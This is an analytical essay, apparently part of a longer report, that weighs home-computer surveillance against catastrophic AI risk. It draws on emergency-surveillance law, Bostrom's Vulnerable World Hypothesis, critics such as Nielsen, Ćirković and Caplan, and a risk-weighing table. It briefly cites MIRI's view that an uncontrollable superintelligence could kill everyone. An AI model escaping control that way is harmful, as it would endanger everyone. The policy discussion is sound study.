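The U.S. Constitution has no clause suspending the Fourth Amendment in an emergency. Police may search without a warrant when there is no time to get one, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that its decision leaves this exception in place. The exception could cover a raid on a house where someone was about to finish training a dangerous model, but it would not easily justify years of routine monitoring. In 1972 the court rejected a claim that the president could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant to protect national security, though it did not decide what he could do about agents of foreign powers.

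European governments have more room to require monitoring in an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights, including the right to private life, during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". Any measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires. The emergency has to be actual or imminent, but in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state need not wait for a disaster before acting. It also observed that it had never required an emergency to be temporary. This could matter for a compute limit, which would have to last as long as dangerous training remained possible. EU law and national constitutions would still apply.

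Emergency measures can also run for years before a court examines them. After the 2001 attacks, the American government secretly began collecting records of most domestic phone calls. In early 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the people suing couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Leaks revealed the phone-records programme a few months later. In 2015, more than 13 years after that programme began, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Owners could challenge a publicly announced control in every graphics card much sooner, but they might not learn about a secret change to what it detected.

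## The philosophical argument over surveillance and catastrophic risk

Philosophers have asked whether a danger could be so great that people ought to give up some of the rights that constitutions and treaties protect. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gives the best-known argument that it could. The paper is about technology in general and hardly mentions AI, so applying its argument to home computers takes some extra steps.

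### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

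Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stay quiet, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have made the same discovery anyway. A government could not have collected all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

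Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

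Bostrom examines four possible responses. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although giving up a few dangerous lines of research could help. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He compares a country that refused such surveillance out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

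He illustrates what the policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. It doesn't need to break encryption, because the cameras can record what people type and what is on their screens.

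Bostrom assumes a future price of about $140 a year to monitor one person, and calculates that monitoring everyone would then cost less than 1 percent of world output. At that price, however, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.1 trillion, a little over 1 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1 percent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary policing could cover the cost.

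He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. If the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system that the authorities kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce this risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate.

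Bostrom claims only to give a reason for surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh, and he explicitly leaves the overall judgement open. But he argues that a state may need to build a surveillance system before it sees a particular threat, because it could have only hours or days of warning.

### What would have to be true of home AI training

Bostrom's argument supports monitoring home computers only if four things are true:

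1. One person or a small group could cause a catastrophe with a model trained at home.
2. Defences against that model would fail.
3. Some of the people able to train such a model would do it.
4. Monitoring would stop nearly all of them.

Someone who thinks each of these four claims has an even chance of being true, independently of the others, should put the chance that all four are true at one in sixteen.

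The argument for surveillance depends heavily on how much harm one model could do. Bostrom contrasts two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they make a germ that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Training a model for a year on a gaming card might take a similar effort. MIRI's researchers believe that an AI much smarter than people would plausibly kill everyone, which would make it more like the germ. A model that helped criminals break into computers would be more like the bomb, and ordinary policing might be enough.

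Scher and colleagues expect defence to fail because some methods of attack, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to use and impossibly hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may act first. This is plausible, but the outcome also depends on who else has powerful AI. Without a ban, large developers would reach any given capability years before home users, and could use it to design vaccines or repair software. A ban removes that head start because it keeps the defenders' models weak too. If people then broke the ban at home while data centres obeyed it, the world might be worse defended than with no ban. Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody can safely use the stronger models for defence.

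Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, but only about three of the roughly three million people who own a top-end gaming card. Sceptics doubt that so many people want mass destruction. Most terrorists have political aims that the end of civilisation would defeat, and people who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and often badly organised. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and tried to make biological weapons. Its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people. This record is reassuring about weapons that are hard to make, but much less so about one that a single person could make at home.

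If MIRI is right about how hard advanced AI is to control, someone who hoped to cure a disease or get rich could cause a catastrophe by accident. Bostrom describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each take a risky step alone, at least one is likely to misjudge it and go ahead, even if nearly everyone else sees that it is unwise.

The number of people who might train a dangerous model is therefore probably much larger than the number who want mass destruction. If one in a thousand owners of top-end cards would ignore the danger, there would be 3,000 such people. But most of them, unlike members of the apocalyptic residual, would be afraid of prison. If ordinary criminal law deterred 99 percent of them, 30 would remain. This makes it harder to argue for constant surveillance, because the law would deter most of these people without it.

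Bostrom's own reasoning shows how reliable the monitoring would have to be. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a technology, and the number needed for devastation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of attackers then removes 10 percent of the risk (ln 2 / ln 1,000). By the same calculation, monitoring that stops nine attackers in ten removes a third of the risk, and monitoring that stops 99 in 100 removes two-thirds. If a single model were certain to be enough to devastate civilisation, stopping 99 in 100 would hardly help, because ten attackers would still succeed.

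Even 99 in 100 looks optimistic for home computers, because detectors have limits and many machines could stay offline. The panopticon would do better because it monitors people instead of chips, and a camera worn around someone's neck would show them plugging in the graphics cards.

False alarms would be a problem too. Bostrom guesses that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The detector assumed earlier produced about a thousand wrong flags for each right one, which is ten times as many.

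His argument for building the system in advance is weaker for home computers than for easy nukes, because people could see the danger coming. Under the projections given earlier, 16 H100s would reach a given capability about four years before one gaming card. A sudden invention could shorten that warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at a factor of three per year, so a similar gain would shorten the warning by less than half. A completely different way of building AI that needed very little compute might leave no warning.

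### Objections to universal surveillance

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but doubts the remedy. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. Nielsen thinks many technologists assume this without an argument. He believed it for most of his life too, but the past century of science has made him less sure.

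Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe. He points out that the answer depends on conditions in a society as well as on the laws of physics. Fire is much less dangerous in a place with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and a germ is less dangerous to people who are immune to it.

A state could make a dangerous AI model on a home computer less harmful without interfering with anyone's computer. If a model could design a deadly virus, the person using it would still need to obtain the DNA. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. For models that help people commit particular crimes, this kind of protection looks better than monitoring every computer, but it would be much less effective against an AI that could outwit all the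 defenders.

Nielsen says it is far from clear that any benefit would justify the panopticon, and he suspects there are alternatives. But he asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible. He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done, considering how much they know. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

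The comparison with companies is not very reassuring, because governments can imprison people and Apple can't. Governments have often used controls on personal devices against dissidents and religious believers. On home computers, Nielsen's guarantee would also require a detector that can tell dangerous training from harmless training, and nobody has built one.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks the urn metaphor makes invention look too random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, including which ones depend on which others. With such a map, governments could avoid the catastrophic technologies (the urn's black balls) and have less need to watch everyone.

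This approach suits home AI training unusually well, because researchers already know what would make such training possible and measure progress in algorithms and chips every year. But nobody knows the most important detail, which is what level of capability would be catastrophic.

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death and the regime persecutes her, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If surveillance gradually became totalitarian, it would produce more enemies of civilisation, and governments would then want more surveillance.

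He supports this with a novel and some scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but no measurements. The effect would also have to be very large to cancel the benefit of good monitoring. If monitoring stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the number of people trying would have to rise a thousandfold, whereas if it stops nine in ten, a tenfold rise is enough. The objection is therefore most serious for monitoring that lets many attempts through, which is probably the only kind available for home computers. Ćirković accepts that an unlucky world might need the panopticon.

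The economist Bryan Caplan raised a more basic objection in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He argued that a permanent world tyranny would itself be a global catastrophe, perhaps worse than extinction. Past totalitarian states lost wars or had later leaders who stopped believing in the system, partly because those leaders could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours, and better surveillance would help it find dissenters. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

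The 5 percent is a guess, but the reasoning behind it applies to a compute limit on home computers, because the limit would have to cover every country. The MIRI draft would leave national governments in place, and the rivalry between America and China would still restrain each of them abroad, but that rivalry would not protect their own citizens. Every government in the coalition would have similar controls over people's computers, so a dissident who escaped abroad would still face them.

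### The dispute over chips and concentrated power

More recently, people have disputed whether controls on AI chips would concentrate power or spread it out. Schneider-Joseph, who tried and failed to find a narrow and private way to check chips, thinks strict controls could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. Whoever ran them would be powerful because the controls would be so severe and computing power is so valuable. He considers it especially dangerous to introduce them while democracies are weakening, since politicians could use them to stay in office for good. The result could be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering.

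Some people reply that governments already control uranium without much harm to anyone's freedom. Schneider-Joseph answers that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. A chip has countless legitimate uses, so an inspector who wants to control what it does has to watch the person using it. He believes severe controls would probably create much greater risks than they would prevent, but gives no figures.

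Scott Alexander defended Plan A against similar criticism in Astral Codex Ten, without mentioning Schneider-Joseph. He compared its rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but hardly affect most other people. He expected Plan A to move the chip industry from about the middle of the range for regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile, and he saw no reason why that should lead to a surveillance state.

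Alexander also argued that Plan A would spread power. Without it, he expected one company to win the AI race, perhaps sharing control with its government. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, and countries would share a rising limit on capabilities. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. He admitted that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

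Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the controls in their treaty, but argue that an unrestrained race carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument assumes somebody could make the AI obey, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. If nobody could, the likely result would be extinction instead of dictatorship. Both outcomes count against an unrestrained race, so the argument works reasonably well for limits on data centres.

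These replies would be much weaker if home computers became dangerous. Alexander contrasts Xanax with cocaine, whose prohibition led to no-knock raids and street searches. The government controls Xanax mostly by inspecting businesses that want to keep their licences, but to control cocaine it has to pursue people who hide it. A dangerous graphics card would be more like cocaine, because millions of people would own one and some would hide it. Plan A's remedies for consumer chips would still avoid surveillance, but for the reasons given earlier they probably wouldn't stop someone who needed only one card.

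MIRI's comparison with an unrestrained race also leaves the question of home monitoring open, because by then the choice would be between a treaty with home monitoring and the same treaty without it. Under both, the limits on data centres would already stop a large company from gaining sole control of a superintelligence. Home monitoring's only added benefit would be to prevent someone from gaining that power with a model trained at home, or to save a treaty that would otherwise collapse. Such a collapse is a serious possibility, because either America or China might leave the treaty if each suspected the other of training forbidden models on millions of unmonitored gaming cards.

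Schneider-Joseph's argument would become stronger if compute limits applied to personal computers. An inspector at a data centre can at least deal with a company that stands between the state and the individual user, but at home the owner of the chip is also the user.

### Weighing one risk against the other

Both sides are comparing risks, so the disagreement can be written as an inequality. Monitoring is justified only if

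p × s × C > t × T

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe from home-trained AI without monitoring, s is the fraction of p that monitoring removes, and C is the harm of the catastrophe. Similarly, t is how much monitoring raises the chance of a lasting tyranny, and T is the harm of that tyranny. Even if the inequality holds, monitoring could be a bad idea, because the inequality omits financial costs, lost privacy and inspections of innocent people.

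Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. That estimate covers all AI, including models trained in data centres, so it is probably too high for p. The table uses 10 percent and 1 percent. For s, it uses the values calculated above, which are one third for monitoring that stops nine in ten attackers and two-thirds for monitoring that stops 99 in 100. The harm of the catastrophe counts as 1, and all the other numbers are invented for illustration.

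| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share removed (s) | Added chance of tyranny (t) | Harm of tyranny (T) | Weighted risk removed | Weighted risk added | Does monitoring pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Two-thirds | 1% | 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.5% | Yes, easily |
| 10% | One-third | 5% | 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.5% | Yes, narrowly |
| 10% | One-third | 5% | 1 | 3.3% | 5% | No |
| 10% | Two-thirds | 5% | 2 | 6.7% | 10% | No |
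| 1% | Two-thirds | 1% | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.5% | Yes, narrowly |
| 1% | One-third | 1% | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.5% | No |

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether monitoring is justified. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and monitoring cuts that chance by a third, the conclusion depends on whether a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe or equally bad. If the chance is 1 percent, it depends on how many attackers the monitoring stops.

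Some philosophers argue that extinction is far worse than any other disaster because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived afterwards. This makes C enormous, but T would be enormous too if a tyranny never ended, because it would also affect all those future people. The argument favours monitoring only if the tyranny would eventually end. A thousand years of oppression would be terrible, but civilisation could recover from it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether surveillance would make a tyranny permanent, as Caplan feared.

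Nobody can measure t, because none of the cases of government controls on personal devices described earlier involved a worldwide regime that was impossible to remove. Even a small yearly risk would add up, because monitoring would have to continue for as long as home computers were dangerous. For example, a 0.1 percent chance each year comes to about 5 percent over 50 years.

MIRI and Schneider-Joseph disagree about whether controls raise or lower the chance of tyranny. If home monitoring prevented someone from using a superintelligence to take over the world, t could be negative, in which case monitoring would reduce both risks and pass the test whatever the harms were. If it mainly gave governments more power over their citizens, t would be positive and might be large.

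Whether a control is justified also depends on its design. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and tyranny would be just as bad. Suppose also that a fixed cap built into new graphics cards would remove only a sixth of that risk, about 1.7 percentage points, but would add just 0.1 points to the chance of tyranny because it sent no data to anyone. The cap would reduce the total risk. Monitoring that removed twice as much of the risk of catastrophe, about 3.3 points, but added 5 points to the chance of tyranny would add more risk than it removed. A state could therefore do better with a control that stops fewer people if that control is much harder to abuse.

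### Stopping before home computers become dangerous

Some supporters of a ban deny that anyone will have to choose between surveillance and catastrophic risk. They say governments can anticipate dangerous home computers and stop the research and chip improvements that would make them possible. If this worked, home graphics cards would never be able to train a catastrophic model, and nobody would need to monitor them.

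Bostrom partly supports this idea. Although he rejects a general halt to technology, he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. His example is enriching uranium with lasers. A cheaper method would make bombs easier to build, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. But he warns that delay alone doesn't solve a long-lasting danger that has no good defence.

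Stopping improvements in consumer chips would require very little surveillance, because inspectors could check the products at the factories without knowing who bought them. It would disadvantage everyone who wanted a faster computer, including scientists and film-makers. It would also not be enough on its own, because better algorithms could still bring today's gaming cards up to the MIRI draft's limit in about five and a half years, as calculated earlier.

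Governments would therefore also have to stop research into better algorithms. Supporters compare this to controls on nuclear weapons research. Most physicists can work freely, but the authorities would soon step in if someone were developing a cheap way to enrich uranium. Supporters say most computer scientists could likewise carry on as before, and officials would intervene only if someone tried to publish a method that made AI training much more efficient. They also expect that companies would stop investing in such research and that a strong taboo, like the one against cloning humans, would discourage most of the remaining researchers.

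Critics reply that algorithms are harder to control than bombs. Physicists still freely publish basic research on lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment easier, because a long and visible process separates that research from a weapon. The gap is much smaller in AI, where a general discovery about neural networks may also be a better way to train them, and a person can test some ideas on one graphics card. Far more people would probably want to do this in their spare time than design a nuclear weapon. These amateurs might make slow progress, since small experiments don't always predict what works in large training runs, but the critics' argument holds even if only a few succeed and publish their results.

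Enforcement would also intrude on researchers. Besides interviews, Scher and colleagues propose intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for methods not on an approved list, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues want these measures to be as non-invasive as possible, and they point out that governments already restrict the publication of some nuclear research.

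If 50,000 people had the necessary skills, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues consider likely, the state would have one researcher to monitor for every 20,000 home computers, assuming a billion computers. Monitoring researchers would affect far fewer people but invade their privacy more, because an interviewer would ask what they are working on and which ideas they have discussed with colleagues, while a detector on a graphics card measures power use and memory traffic. The monitoring could continue for decades, and the state would have to decide which questions in computer science people may study. It would also have to find new researchers among students and hobbyists as they learned the same skills, many of whom would do their first experiments on a computer at home.
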